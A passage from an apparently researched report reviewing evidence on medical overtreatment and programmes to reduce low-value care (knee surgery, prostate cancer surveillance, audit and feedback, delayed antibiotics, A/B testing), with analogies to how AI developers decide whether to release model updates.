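Both groups improved a great deal and by about the same amount. X-rays showed that arthritis had progressed in 72% of the real surgery group and 60% of the sham group, a difference that could have been due to chance. After ten years, the operation had still not improved symptoms or function, according to HealthDay's *Partial meniscectomy for degenerative tear shows no benefit at 10 years* (2026). By then, the patients who had the real operation also had worse arthritis and were more likely to need a new knee, as HealthDay's *Common knee surgery doesn't help, might actually make things worse* (2026) reported.

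Some surgeons dispute how widely this result applies. *Summary Statement to Guardian Article* (2026), from the British knee surgeons' association BASK, argues that the operation can help some patients who haven't improved after three to six months of structured physiotherapy. This is the weaker of its two points, because FIDELITY admitted only patients whose symptoms had lasted more than three months and hadn't responded to ordinary non-surgical care. The statement also points out that at least two thirds of the Finnish patients had worn cartilage, although their X-rays had shown no established arthritis. That is a fair reason not to apply the result to every torn meniscus.

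The sham operation matters a lot because a trial without one can't separate the effect of surgery from the effect of expecting it to work. *Knee Arthroscopic Surgery in Middle-Aged Patients With Meniscal Symptoms* describes a trial that compared surgery plus exercise with exercise alone, so patients knew whether they had had surgery. Those who had it reported less pain after a year, but the difference had disappeared by five years.

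### Why doctors overtreat

Good evidence shows that payment affects treatment. In 1997 Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, redrew the regions it used to set doctors' fees, so fees changed for reasons unrelated to local patients. In *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, Clemens and Gottlieb (2014) found that a 2% rise in fees led doctors to provide about 3% more care. The increase was largest for elective procedures, where doctors have more discretion. The extra care seemed to make little difference to patients' health, although that estimate was imprecise.

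Patients' requests also have a large effect on what doctors prescribe. In *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants*, Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) sent actors to see 152 doctors, who had agreed to such visits but didn't know which patients were actors. Some actors described adjustment disorder, a reaction to stress that often passes without drugs. Doctors prescribed an antidepressant to 10% of those who didn't ask for one, 39% of those who asked for medication in general, and 55% of those who named a brand. But a general request also helped actors who described major depression, for whom a drug was more often appropriate, raising their chance of a prescription from 31% to 76%.

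The evidence on lawsuits comes mostly from doctors' own reports. In a survey of 2,106 American doctors, *Overtreatment in the United States* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2017) found that 85% gave fear of malpractice claims as a reason for overtreatment and 59% gave pressure from patients. Doctors may prefer to blame lawyers rather than money, although 71% also thought that doctors were more likely to perform unnecessary procedures when they profited from them. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) tested the effect of lawsuits more directly by studying US service members, who couldn't sue over treatment in military hospitals. It found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Fear of lawsuits therefore probably causes some overtreatment, but less than doctors think.

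Researchers can check whether doctors overestimate benefits by comparing their estimates with trial results. *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests* (Hoffmann and Del Mar, 2017) reviewed 48 studies of about 13,000 clinicians. The clinicians rarely estimated accurately, and they more often overestimated benefits and underestimated harms than the reverse. The review shows that these errors are common, but it does not show how many unnecessary treatments they cause.

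Doctors can also credit a treatment with a recovery that would have happened anyway. People tend to seek surgery when their pain is at its worst, so many would feel better a few months later without it. A knee surgeon sees patients' symptom scores improve by almost 30 points after the operation, but can't tell without a sham group that sham surgery works equally well. Sihvonen and colleagues note that supporters of the operation cite this improvement as evidence that it works. There is very strong evidence that patients recover without real surgery. Years of watching patients recover very likely influence doctors too, though that is harder to measure.

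### The ProtecT trial

Prostate cancer is probably the best example of doctors learning not to treat. A blood test for PSA, a protein made by the prostate, can reveal cancer long before it causes symptoms. It finds some aggressive cancers early, but also many that would never have harmed the patient. Treating these harmless cancers with surgery or radiotherapy can leave men with incontinence, bowel problems or erectile dysfunction.

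Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 British men aged 50 to 69 had a PSA test as part of the ProtecT trial. Doctors found cancer that seemed confined to the prostate in 2,664 of them, and 1,643 agreed to be randomly assigned to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Monitored men had a PSA test every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that. A PSA rise of at least 50% within a year, or any concern from the patient or doctor, triggered a review, which could lead to more tests or treatment.

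Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported what had happened after a median of 15 years:

| | Monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Died of any cause | 124 (22.8%) | 117 (21.2%) | 115 (21.1%) |
| Cancer spread | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Had surgery or radiotherapy | 333 (61%) | 500 (90%) | 504 (92%) |

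About 97% of the men in each group hadn't died of prostate cancer, and chance could easily explain the differences in deaths between the groups. But so few men died of it that the results don't prove the three options are equally safe. They are compatible with surgery cutting the risk of dying from prostate cancer by two thirds or raising it by more than a third.

However, the cancer spread in about twice as many men under monitoring. Surgeons would have to operate on about 21 men to prevent one such case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a man weighs a small chance of the cancer spreading against a much larger chance of side effects.

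About 30% of the monitored men had surgery or radiotherapy within three years, often with no evidence that the cancer had progressed. Hamdy and colleagues think these early switches probably reflected anxiety in the patients or their doctors. Many people found waiting difficult even in a trial designed to test it, with regular tests and a protocol.

ProtecT's monitoring was also cruder than today's, relying mainly on PSA and not using modern MRI scans. Under newer classification methods, up to a third of the men were at intermediate or high risk. Low-risk men who get better monitoring today will probably do better than the monitored group did, although the trial can't show by how much.

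### How not treating became normal

Active surveillance means monitoring a cancer closely, intending to cure it if it starts to look dangerous. Doctors have widely adopted it for low-risk prostate cancer. *Population‐level diagnostic and radiation treatment trends of low‐risk prostate cancer* (Monda, Odayar and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of low-risk men in US cancer registries who had neither surgery nor radiotherapy within a year rose from 33.6% in 2010 to 83.4% in 2023. *For Early Prostate Cancer ‘Active Surveillance’ Is Now #1 Choice* (UCSF, 2026) reports that surveillance among US veterans rose from 27% in 2005 to 93% in 2024.

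Surveillance of low-risk men also became more common in other countries. In Sweden, it rose from 40% in 2009 to 74% in 2014, according to *Mini Review on the Use of Clinical Cancer Registers for Prostate Cancer*. In a group of Japanese patients described in *Prostate cancer detection in routine clinical practice*, it rose from 2.3% in 2012 to 68% in 2022.

Laboratory results from surgery confirm the change. When a surgeon removes a prostate and the laboratory finds only the lowest grade of cancer, the operation was probably unnecessary. The share of US prostate operations with this result fell from 32.4% in 2010 to 7.8% in 2020, according to *Trends in Surgical Overtreatment of Prostate Cancer* (2025). The share of radiotherapy patients in the registries who were low-risk also fell, from 33.7% in 2010 to 6.5% in 2023, so doctors didn't simply switch these men to radiotherapy.

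ProtecT can't have started the move to surveillance. Swedish guidelines recommended it in 2007, and most of Sweden's increase came before the trial published its ten-year results in 2016. Hospitals had already been monitoring groups of men and finding few deaths. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a more recent American group of 2,155 men, an estimated 49% had treatment within ten years but only 0.1% died of prostate cancer. Better scans also made doctors more confident that they weren't missing a dangerous tumour.

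Feedback may have helped as well. Sweden's cancer register showed hospital departments in real time how closely they followed the guidelines, and the US veterans' health system tracks the quality of care and reports it to its doctors. These are only correlations, and trials of programmes to reduce unnecessary care are a better test of feedback.

Publishing evidence was clearly not enough to change every doctor. Cooperberg, Meeks and colleagues (2023), in *Time Trends and Variation in the Use of Active Surveillance*, found that the use of active surveillance at nearly 350 US urology practices rose from 26.5% in 2014 to 59.6% in 2021. But rates at individual practices ranged from 4% to 78%, although all had access to the same research.

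### What surveillance involves

A man on surveillance has appointments, tests and a list of results that would change the plan. Under European guidelines for 2026, he has a PSA test at least every six months and a repeat biopsy (a sample of prostate tissue) every two to three years. If his PSA is rising fast enough to double in under three years, he should have an MRI scan and another biopsy. The guidelines advise doctors to base treatment on biopsy-confirmed progression, because a PSA result or scan alone can be misleading.

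Surveillance also differs from watchful waiting, which is for patients whom doctors don't expect a cure to help, usually because they are old or ill. Doctors treat these patients' symptoms if they appear. A man can move from surveillance to watchful waiting as his health declines. Rodríguez-Parras and colleagues describe this as a change in the aim of care, which distinguishes it from a patient missing his tests.

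Hospitals choose their own triggers for treatment. Naranjo, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *Prostate Cancer Active Surveillance*, asked UK hospital organisations for their plans, and 75 replied in time. These were the most common triggers:

- The patient prefers treatment (87%).
- An MRI scan suggests that the cancer has grown beyond the prostate (79%).
- A biopsy shows a clearly more aggressive grade of cancer (75%).
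- Doctors move the patient into a higher risk group (68%).

Having a name and a schedule probably makes waiting easier to accept. A doctor who recommends surveillance can offer the patient something definite and later show that the decision followed a standard plan. But Naranjo and colleagues note that relatives may still see monitoring as "doing nothing".

Active surveillance can turn into doing nothing if nobody runs it properly. Only 25% of the UK hospital organisations kept a regularly updated register of the men they were monitoring, and only 9% audited how many stuck to the plan or dropped out. Among older American men who had no initial treatment, billing records suggest only 39% began monitoring within a year, although some of the rest may have been on watchful waiting. National figures for men who avoid treatment therefore overstate how many are under active surveillance.

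For an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be to keep the current model, set a date to retest it, and write down which results would justify replacing it.

### Undertreatment is real too

The English audit that found overtreatment also found a larger group of men who may have had too little treatment. In 2022, 383 men with low-risk cancer had radical treatment. Of 17,966 men with high-risk or locally advanced cancer, 5,633 didn't have it within a year, nearly 15 times as many. Some of these men were too ill to benefit, but treatment rates ranged from 46% to 87% between teams, so illness is unlikely to explain every untreated case.

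Waiting can lead to more deaths when the disease is more serious. A Scandinavian trial assigned 695 men with prostate cancer, most of them diagnosed without screening, to surgery or watchful waiting. Over up to 29 years of follow-up, prostate cancer killed 20% of the surgery group and 32% of the waiting group. Even for low-grade cancer, a study of 21,282 men in Ontario found that the ten-year death rate from prostate cancer was about one percentage point higher with surveillance than with immediate treatment. The men weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may account for some of that gap.

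South Korea may have had a similar problem after it reduced thyroid cancer diagnoses. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* found that mortality was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018, and raised the possibility that doctors had overlooked high-risk patients. The evidence is uncertain, since deaths per patient can rise just because doctors stop diagnosing harmless cancers. Still, people who judge a campaign against overtreatment only by the treatments it prevented would miss this kind of harm.

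### How well the comparison fits model updates

Each cause of overtreatment has a rough equivalent at an AI developer, but some are closer than others.

| Cause in medicine | Closest equivalent for a model update | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per service | Staff get credit for launches | Most subscribers pay the same whether or not the model changes |
| Fear of lawsuits for not acting | Fear of blame for falling behind | People harmed by a new model have a clearer complaint than people who never got a better one |
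| Patients' expectations | Customers and managers expect a release | Few users ask for a particular update, and some prefer the old model |
| Overestimated benefit | Lucky test scores make a candidate look too good | A developer can retest a candidate fairly cheaply |
| Recovery credited to treatment | Ratings improve after an update for other reasons | An A/B test can separate the two |

A developer can easily miss the last of these when changing a model in response to complaints. Suppose complaints average 100 a week but vary at random, and the team releases a fix whenever complaints reach 130. The following week, complaints will average about 100 even if the fix does nothing, so it will seem to have reduced them by about 23%.

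Developers have an advantage over most surgeons because users in an A/B test often don't know which version they have, just as patients in FIDELITY didn't know whether their surgery was real. A developer could also run a sham release, announcing an update but leaving some volunteers on the existing model, to measure how much of the improvement in ratings came from the announcement. The volunteers would have to agree to this in advance, as the Finnish patients did.

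The comparison is also weaker because doctors can operate on one patient and monitor the next, while a developer usually gives everyone the same update. Suppose an update makes things 1 point better for 80% of users and 3 points worse for the other 20%. Releasing it to everyone would raise the average by 0.2 points, while releasing it only to the people it helps would raise it by 0.8. A developer can do that only if it can identify those people or let users choose between versions. Releasing the same update everywhere also removes the kind of regional differences in treatment that help medical researchers spot overtreatment.

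A large part of the case for waiting is that a man whose prostate cancer is under surveillance can still choose surgery next year, whereas surgery can't be undone. This argument is much weaker for a model update, when the developer can roll it back, as is often possible.

Developers face competition, which has no close equivalent in ProtecT. A monitored patient is no worse off because other men had surgery, but a developer that holds back an update may lose customers to a rival. Holding it back may not protect those customers either, since the rival's newest model could have faults of its own.

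Finally, a low-risk cancer usually causes no symptoms, while an incumbent model often has known faults. If an update fixes a serious security weakness, the incumbent is more like a high-risk cancer, and keeping it would be undertreatment. If the candidate also contains harmful changes, the developer may be able to release only the fix.

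## Trials of programmes to reduce unnecessary care

Researchers have run hundreds of randomised trials of programmes to get doctors to provide less low-value care. Some programmes teach doctors or patients about such care, some show doctors their own records, and others change how doctors order drugs and tests. On average these programmes reduce low-value care modestly, but the effect varies a lot from place to place.

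### How much the programmes achieve

*Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent synthesis. It covers 140 randomised trials, mostly in family doctors' practices. Of these, 75 were meant to reduce antibiotic use, since antibiotics don't help against colds and other viral infections. The rest dealt mainly with other drugs, scans and laboratory tests. Half the trials followed doctors for less than about nine months.

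The best-supported method was education combined with audit and feedback, which had an odds ratio of 0.73 across twenty trials. Audit and feedback means measuring how often a doctor does something, comparing the figure with a standard or with other doctors' figures, and reporting the result to the doctor.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio is the odds with a programme divided by the odds without it, so a ratio below 1 means the programme reduced the practice. Suppose 40% of patients receive a drug they don't need. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. A programme with an odds ratio of 0.73 would lower the odds to 0.49, so about 33 of every 100 patients would still get the drug, seven fewer than before.

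These are the results for the main methods, with the last column showing what would happen to the 40% in the example:

| Method | Trials | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education for doctors | 11 | 0.86 (0.72 to 1.03) | 36% |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | 0.82 (0.67 to 1.00) | 35% |
| Education for doctors, with audit and feedback | 20 | 0.73 (0.63 to 0.84) | 33% |
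| Education for patients | 4 | 0.70 (0.30 to 1.66) | 32% |
| Education for doctors and patients | 10 | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.83) | 30% |
| Education for doctors and patients, with audit and feedback | 5 | 0.57 (0.33 to 1.00) | 28% |

For each single method, the confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) reaches 1, so the method may have no effect. Programmes that included patients had the lowest ratios, but Raudasoja and colleagues rated their certainty as moderate for the 0.73 result and low for all the others.

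The average effect is a poor guide to what will happen at a particular clinic. Raudasoja and colleagues also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range of effects to expect in new settings. For education with audit and feedback, the interval runs from 0.41 to 1.30. In the example, the share of patients getting the unneeded drug could fall to 21% or rise to 46%. Raudasoja and colleagues therefore advise anyone who adopts a programme to measure its local effect.

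The intensity of the programmes explains some of the variation. More intensive versions of the combination had an odds ratio of 0.59, compared with 0.82 for lighter ones. The combination also worked in trials that randomised whole groups, such as practices (0.65), but not in trials that randomised individuals (1.00). When individuals were randomised, doctors in the control group may have picked up the message from colleagues, which would hide a real effect. Or these programmes may work mainly by changing what a whole practice considers normal. Raudasoja and colleagues thought the difference between the two trial designs had low credibility, so it may also reflect which trials happened to use which design.

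### Does the choice of method matter?

*What are Effective Strategies to Reduce Low-Value Care?* (Heus, van Dulmen and colleagues, 2023) analysed 121 randomised trials. Of the 109 that compared a programme with usual care, 75 found a statistically significant reduction. The median relative reduction was 17%, which would lower the share of patients receiving unnecessary care from 40% to 33%, as in the example above. Heus and colleagues found no sign that any type or number of methods worked best.

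*Effectiveness of de-implementation of low-value healthcare practices* (Kien, Daxenbichler and colleagues, 2024) summarised 46 earlier reviews and found that results differed by type of programme. Changes to equipment and workflow consistently reduced low-value care in nine of the 13 reviews that examined them, while education for clinicians produced at least partial reductions in only six of 12.

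The disagreement probably comes largely from how the two teams measured success. Heus and colleagues compared the size of the reductions. Kien and colleagues often had to count how many studies reached statistical significance, and recorded "no change" if half or fewer did. Suppose two methods both reduce prescribing by 5 percentage points, but researchers test one in ten large trials, nine of which reach significance, and the other in ten small trials, four of which do. Counting would show a reduction for the first method and "no change" for the second. Kien and colleagues acknowledge that counting may have exaggerated the differences between methods.

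Their overview also included studies without a control group, which tend to show larger reductions. In one review of laboratory testing that they cite, the median reduction was 25% in studies without a concurrent control group and 17% in studies with one. Heus and colleagues' comparison avoids both problems, but it could easily miss a real difference because its trials involved different practices and starting points.

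It is also unclear whether several methods work better than one. They appear to in the table above, but most of that evidence comes from separate trials rather than direct comparisons. Kien and colleagues found that, of eight reviews with usable comparisons, six showed similar results for single and combined methods and two favoured combinations.

There is more evidence on what makes feedback work. In 2025, Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues reviewed 292 trials in *Audit and feedback*. Doctors' practice improved by a median of 2.7 percentage points and a weighted average of 6.2. At least a quarter of the outcomes didn't improve. Feedback seemed to work better when it covered the individual doctor instead of the team, compared that doctor with the top performers, and came with a specific plan for improvement. Comparing doctors with the average of all their peers made no clear difference, perhaps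 because about half of them learn that they are already doing better than most.

Most of this research, though, is about getting doctors to do more. *Trends in behaviour change techniques for implementing and de-implementing healthcare practices* (Duncan, Patey and colleagues, 2026) examined 261 of the trials, which tried to change 942 kinds of behaviour. Only 179 of those behaviours were things doctors should do less. The trials' designers used much the same techniques to increase behaviours as to reduce them. One apparent difference is that they gave feedback on the results of the behaviour for 22% of the behaviours to increase and 11% of those to reduce. The analysis can't show why, but it is easier to report what happened after a vaccination than what happened because a doctor didn't order a scan.

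Programmes can also work through patients, whose requests strongly influence prescribing. *Engaging patients in de-implementation interventions to reduce low-value clinical care* (Sypes, de Grood and colleagues, 2020) found a relative reduction of 26% in low-value care in randomised trials. Some individual trials found much larger effects. In a British trial, 19.5% of patients received an antibiotic prescription when the practice used an interactive booklet about respiratory infections, compared with 40.8% under usual care. In a Canadian trial, 27% of older people stopped taking benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, after getting a booklet about the risks and how to taper off, compared with 4.5% of those who did not get the booklet.

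All these estimates depend on trials that were often flawed. Raudasoja and colleagues checked each trial for six possible sources of bias, and only 26 of the 140 had a low risk on all six. Missing data was the most common weakness. They also left 43 trials out of their averages because the reports lacked the necessary figures. If trials with disappointing results were more likely to lack these figures, the true average effect is smaller than 0.73 suggests.

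### Written justifications and comparison with peers

Teaching doctors the guidelines won't reduce overprescribing much if they already know them and prescribe anyway. Daniella Meeker led a trial based on this reasoning, and its protocol is *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*. The trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. It targeted antibiotics prescribed for colds, acute bronchitis and flu, for which they were inappropriate. The main results appeared in 2016.

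Every clinician received some education about the guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice to none, one, two or all three of these measures for 18 months:

- Suggested alternatives: the electronic record system offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- Accountable justification: the system asked clinicians to write down why they were prescribing an antibiotic.
- Peer comparison: clinicians got a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the colleagues who had the lowest rates.

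The justification prompt put some social pressure on the clinician. In a pilot described in *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, the prompt summarised the relevant guideline and warned that the clinician's explanation would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A clinician who cancelled the prescription didn't have to write anything.

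Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the controls, but it fell significantly more with written justification and with peer comparison. Suggested alternatives did not clearly beat the control group. The researchers then removed all three measures and watched for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing:

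| Group | When the measures ended | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

After a year, only peer comparison was still significantly better than the control group. Its gap with the control group had shrunk from 9.4 points to 5.5, while the gap for written justification had shrunk from 8.1 to 1.6. The gaps shrank partly because the control group kept improving. They also aren't exact measures of each method's effect, because the groups may have started at different rates.

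The researchers suggested that clinicians may have noticed the loss of the prompts sooner than the end of a monthly email, and that peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves. Neither explanation is certain, and in an earlier trial of audit and feedback, prescribing returned to its original level once the feedback stopped. The clinicians were also volunteers from selected clinics, who may have been unusually willing to change.

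The pilot shows why this research needs control groups. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that the antibiotic prescribing rate for diagnoses that didn't call for them fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year. A clinic that had introduced the prompts without a control group would have credited them with a cut of almost 80%. Yet none of the three measures had a statistically significant effect on that rate, because prescribing also fell among clinicians who didn't get them. The education given to all the clinicians, the knowledge that researchers were watching, or a wider trend could have caused the fall.

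A clinician could also avoid the justification prompt by recording a diagnosis for which antibiotics are acceptable. If that had been common in the pilot, prescribing for other respiratory diagnoses should have risen. Instead, it fell from 40.2% to 25.3%, which is some evidence against widespread evasion.

*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* covers seven other studies of peer comparison. It worked in four of them, although two of the three failures were pilots. In one of the successes, doctors got a single letter that combined the comparison with a high-profile sender and recommended actions, so it is unclear which part worked.

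### Delayed prescriptions

A doctor who doubts that a patient needs antibiotics can write a prescription but advise the patient to use it only if the symptoms get worse, or have the patient collect it later if there is no improvement. NIHR's *A strategy of delayed antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections* suggests this could give both patients and doctors a sense of security.

Delayed prescribing greatly reduces antibiotic use compared with an immediate prescription. Kien and colleagues report odds ratios of 0.04 and 0.09 from two analyses. When a practice is common, odds ratios this small can make the reduction look much larger than it is. If 90% of patients with an immediate prescription take the antibiotics, an odds ratio of 0.04 means that 26% of those with a delayed prescription do, a reduction of about 70% rather than 96%. With an odds ratio of 0.09, 45% would take them.

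Delaying antibiotics didn't seem to harm patients. Stuart and colleagues (2021), in *Delayed antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections*, combined data on 55,682 people from nine randomised trials and four observational studies. They compared symptom severity two to four days after the appointment, on a seven-point scale. In the corrected abstract, the average difference was 0.02 points between delayed and immediate antibiotics and 0.003 between delayed antibiotics and none, both far too small for a patient to notice.

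If immediate antibiotics make so little difference, doctors could refuse them and tell patients to come back if they don't recover. According to Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, this leads to the lowest use of antibiotics but may leave patients less satisfied. An earlier version of its review, *Delayed antibiotics for respiratory infections*, found that 92% of patients were satisfied with an immediate prescription, 87% with a delayed one and 83% with none. The last two figures weren't clearly different. Delayed prescription is therefore a compromise that allows some unnecessary antibiotic use but makes it easier for a hesitant doctor not to treat immediately.

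It works because most of these infections clear up on their own. The doctor also sets the condition for treatment in advance, so a patient who gets worse can start the antibiotics without arguing for them again.

### Changed defaults and order forms

Hospitals can change the default settings in the computer systems that doctors use to order many drugs and tests. For example, the form for an opioid painkiller might fill in 10 tablets instead of 30, while still letting the doctor type 30. Changing a default costs almost nothing and doesn't require anyone to change their mind.

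Kien and colleagues found three reviews that covered default quantities for opioids, and the results were inconclusive. Results were better for the broader category of changes to equipment and workflow. In one review of laboratory testing, 36 of 54 studies of such changes found a significant reduction, and the median reduction was about 20%. In another review, on CT scans in emergency departments, 25 of 30 studies did.

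That category is too mixed to count as evidence for defaults. It includes extra staff, new record systems, delayed prescriptions and quick tests done during an appointment, such as a blood test for C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation. These tests reduced antibiotic use for respiratory infections by a little over a fifth. They help the doctor tell who needs treatment, but they may also help by giving the doctor a result to show the patient. Similarly, OpenAI staff could point to two failed evaluations when they cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

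Software that advises doctors without changing the default has also had mixed results. It significantly reduced CT scans in emergency departments in only 10 of 23 studies. The suggested alternatives in the Boston and Los Angeles trial were this kind of advice, and were the least effective of the three measures. Doctors can ignore advice without personal consequences, whereas the record showed when they ignored the justification prompt.

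### Choosing Wisely

The best-known campaign against unnecessary care, Choosing Wisely, relied mainly on published lists. The ABIM Foundation, a charity linked to the body that certifies American internal medicine specialists, launched it in 2012. Nine medical societies contributed 45 examples of tests and treatments that doctors and patients should question. The campaign inspired more than two dozen similar ones in other countries, according to the foundation's retrospective statement, *Choosing Wisely®*.

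The recommendations were specific. For example, PALTmed (2025), a society for clinicians in nursing homes and other long-term care, told its members not to use an indwelling catheter to manage urinary incontinence. The international effort eventually produced more than 500 recommendations.

The lists alone don't appear to have changed much. Sypes and colleagues wrote in 2020 that greater awareness of low-value care had not led to less of it. According to *Are Doctors Choosing Wisely Yet?*, a Chief Healthcare Executive article about two assessments from 2017, the campaign still had a long way to go. In *Physician-suggested strategies for deimplementing low-value care in Swedish primary care* (2026), Augustsson Öfverström, Ingvarsson and colleagues conclude from earlier research that naming practices to avoid isn't enough.

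The ABIM Foundation was more positive. In *Choosing Wisely*, Daniel Wolfson, who helped to run the campaign, cited a 2021 review as evidence that health systems were using the recommendations to reduce low-value services. He had reason to see the campaign favourably, but both views can be right. A hospital can use a list to decide what to reduce, then change its order forms or give its doctors feedback. If it does neither, the list is unlikely to change what doctors order. Another stated aim of the campaign was to start conversations between doctors and patients, and it may have done that without much effect on how many scans doctors ordered.

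Augustsson Öfverström and colleagues asked Swedish family doctors what would help them stop using ineffective practices, and 441 replied. The researchers sorted the suggested measures by who would have to act. They assigned 31 kinds of measure to regional healthcare organisations, 31 to national bodies or others above the regions, and only two to individual doctors, with some measures assigned to more than one level. A survey of volunteers can't show which measures would work, and people tend to think someone else should solve a problem. Still, the doctors were partly right, because an individual doctor can't redesign the ordering system.

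The ABIM Foundation has since discontinued the Choosing Wisely campaign. ASCP (2024), a society for pathologists and laboratory professionals, announced this when it moved its own recommendations into another programme. PALTmed reported that the foundation had encouraged societies to keep developing their own lists. The idea has continued beyond the original campaign, with Sweden launching its own version in 2024.

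### Did patients miss care they needed?

A programme that makes doctors prescribe less might also stop them from prescribing when they should. Most trials couldn't detect this. Of the 140 trials in Raudasoja and colleagues' review, 122 measured the total use of a drug or test, and only 37 separately measured its unnecessary use. *Randomized controlled trials in de-implementation research* covered 227 trials from healthcare more widely, of which 85% measured total use and 28% measured low-value use.

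Suppose a practice writes 100 antibiotic prescriptions a month, of which 60 are unnecessary, and a programme reduces the total to 80. The doctors may have dropped 20 unnecessary prescriptions, or they may have become more reluctant to prescribe in general and dropped 12 unnecessary ones and eight that patients needed. The total doesn't distinguish between these cases. If programmes were judged only by the total, one that frightened doctors out of prescribing altogether would score best. Similarly, a release team judged only by how many updates it held would score best by holding all of them.

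Seventeen of the 140 trials measured appropriate care. Sixteen found no effect or an increase, and one found a possible decrease. Fourteen measured patients' health, and none found that it worsened. Half of those counted return visits or trips to the emergency department, which stayed the same or fell slightly.

This is mildly reassuring because it makes large, common harms unlikely for the programmes that researchers checked, but it is much weaker evidence against rare harms. If holding back treatment seriously harmed one patient in 5,000, a trial that followed 2,000 patients would include no cases about two thirds of the time. Researchers may also have been more likely to check for harm when they had designed the programme carefully, which would make the unchecked programmes riskier than the checked ones.

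### A few large decisions a year

The trials involved decisions that doctors make repeatedly. A small group that makes a few large decisions a year, such as whether to release a model update, can't get the same kind of feedback.

Peer comparison is the hardest of these methods to apply to model releases. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics at 83 of 100 similar appointments, the doctor's underlying rate is probably between 74% and 90%, which is precise enough to compare with a colleague's. If a team releases updates in five of six cycles, its rate is also 83%, but its underlying rate could be anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. There is also no guideline for judging which of the five releases were inappropriate, as there is for prescribing antibiotics for colds. Feedback also seems to work better on individuals than on teams, and groups usually make release decisions.

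Written justification needs only one case, so it could be easier to apply to model launches. But in the trial it probably worked partly because it was a nuisance, which a busy doctor could avoid by cancelling the prescription. A launch team has usually written pages in favour of its update already, so another paragraph won't deter it. At many companies the nuisance may even discourage objections, if the person who wants to stop a launch has to write the case against it. The requirement would also have to be permanent, since most of its apparent effect on doctors had gone a year after the prompts stopped.

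Doctors' use of delay applies only partly to model updates. A group can put off the decision to ship and agree in advance what would make it go ahead. But doubts about a model don't resolve themselves the way a cold usually does. Somebody has to use the time to collect evidence, or the group will face the same decision a month later with more pressure to ship.

Even if a method worked as well for model releases as it does in medicine, its effect would be hard to notice. If a team makes two unjustified releases a year, a 17% reduction would prevent about one every three years. The team couldn't tell from its own record whether the method had helped, so it couldn't follow Raudasoja and colleagues' advice to measure the local effect. It could learn more by applying the method to the separate adjustments that go into each candidate, because it makes many more of those choices. These trials can't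 show whether people who get better at dropping a weak adjustment also get better at holding back a finished update.

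## Stopping decisions in software, drug development and aviation

Software companies, drug companies and airlines regularly decide whether to stop something they have started, and all three fields keep records of how often they do. Most changes that software teams test do not improve the product. More than nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Written rules require airline pilots to abandon a landing when the approach goes wrong, but pilots do so in only about 3% to 5% of those cases.

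### Software: most tested changes don't help

Before a software team runs an A/B test, it usually picks a measure that the change should improve, such as the share of searches that lead to a click. In slides about experiments at Microsoft, Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) reported that a third of the tested ideas improved their target measure, a third made no statistically significant difference and a third made it worse, although the teams had built every feature because they expected it to help.

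Success becomes rarer as a product matures. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) puts the failure rate at 70% for promising ideas in general and at 80% to 90% in well-optimised systems. GrowthBook's *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long-Term Growth*, a post by a company that sells testing software, gives these figures:

| Company or product | Tests that succeed | Successes likely to be false |
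|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing, Microsoft's search engine | 15% | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% | 22% |

GrowthBook gives the same references for all three 10% figures, so they are a rough estimate rather than three separate measurements. Optimizely, which also sells testing software, found that about 12% of experiments won on their main measure. GrowthBook attributes Microsoft's higher rate partly to its teams refining ideas before testing them. A company can therefore raise its success rate by dropping weak ideas before testing them, even if it has no more good ideas than before.

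The last column is calculated from the success rate. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 help. A typical test would detect 80 of those. Of the 900 that don't help, about 2.5%, or 22, would look helpful by chance. The company would have 102 apparent successes, 22% of them false.

The problem gets worse if a team checks the results as they come in and stops the test as soon as they look good. With five evenly spaced checks, a change that does nothing has about a 14% chance of reaching statistical significance at some point, instead of 5%. Half of those false positives would look like improvements, so in the example about 64 useless ideas would pass, and more than 40% of the apparent successes would be false. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it keeps an A/B test running until the candidate looks good enough to launch.

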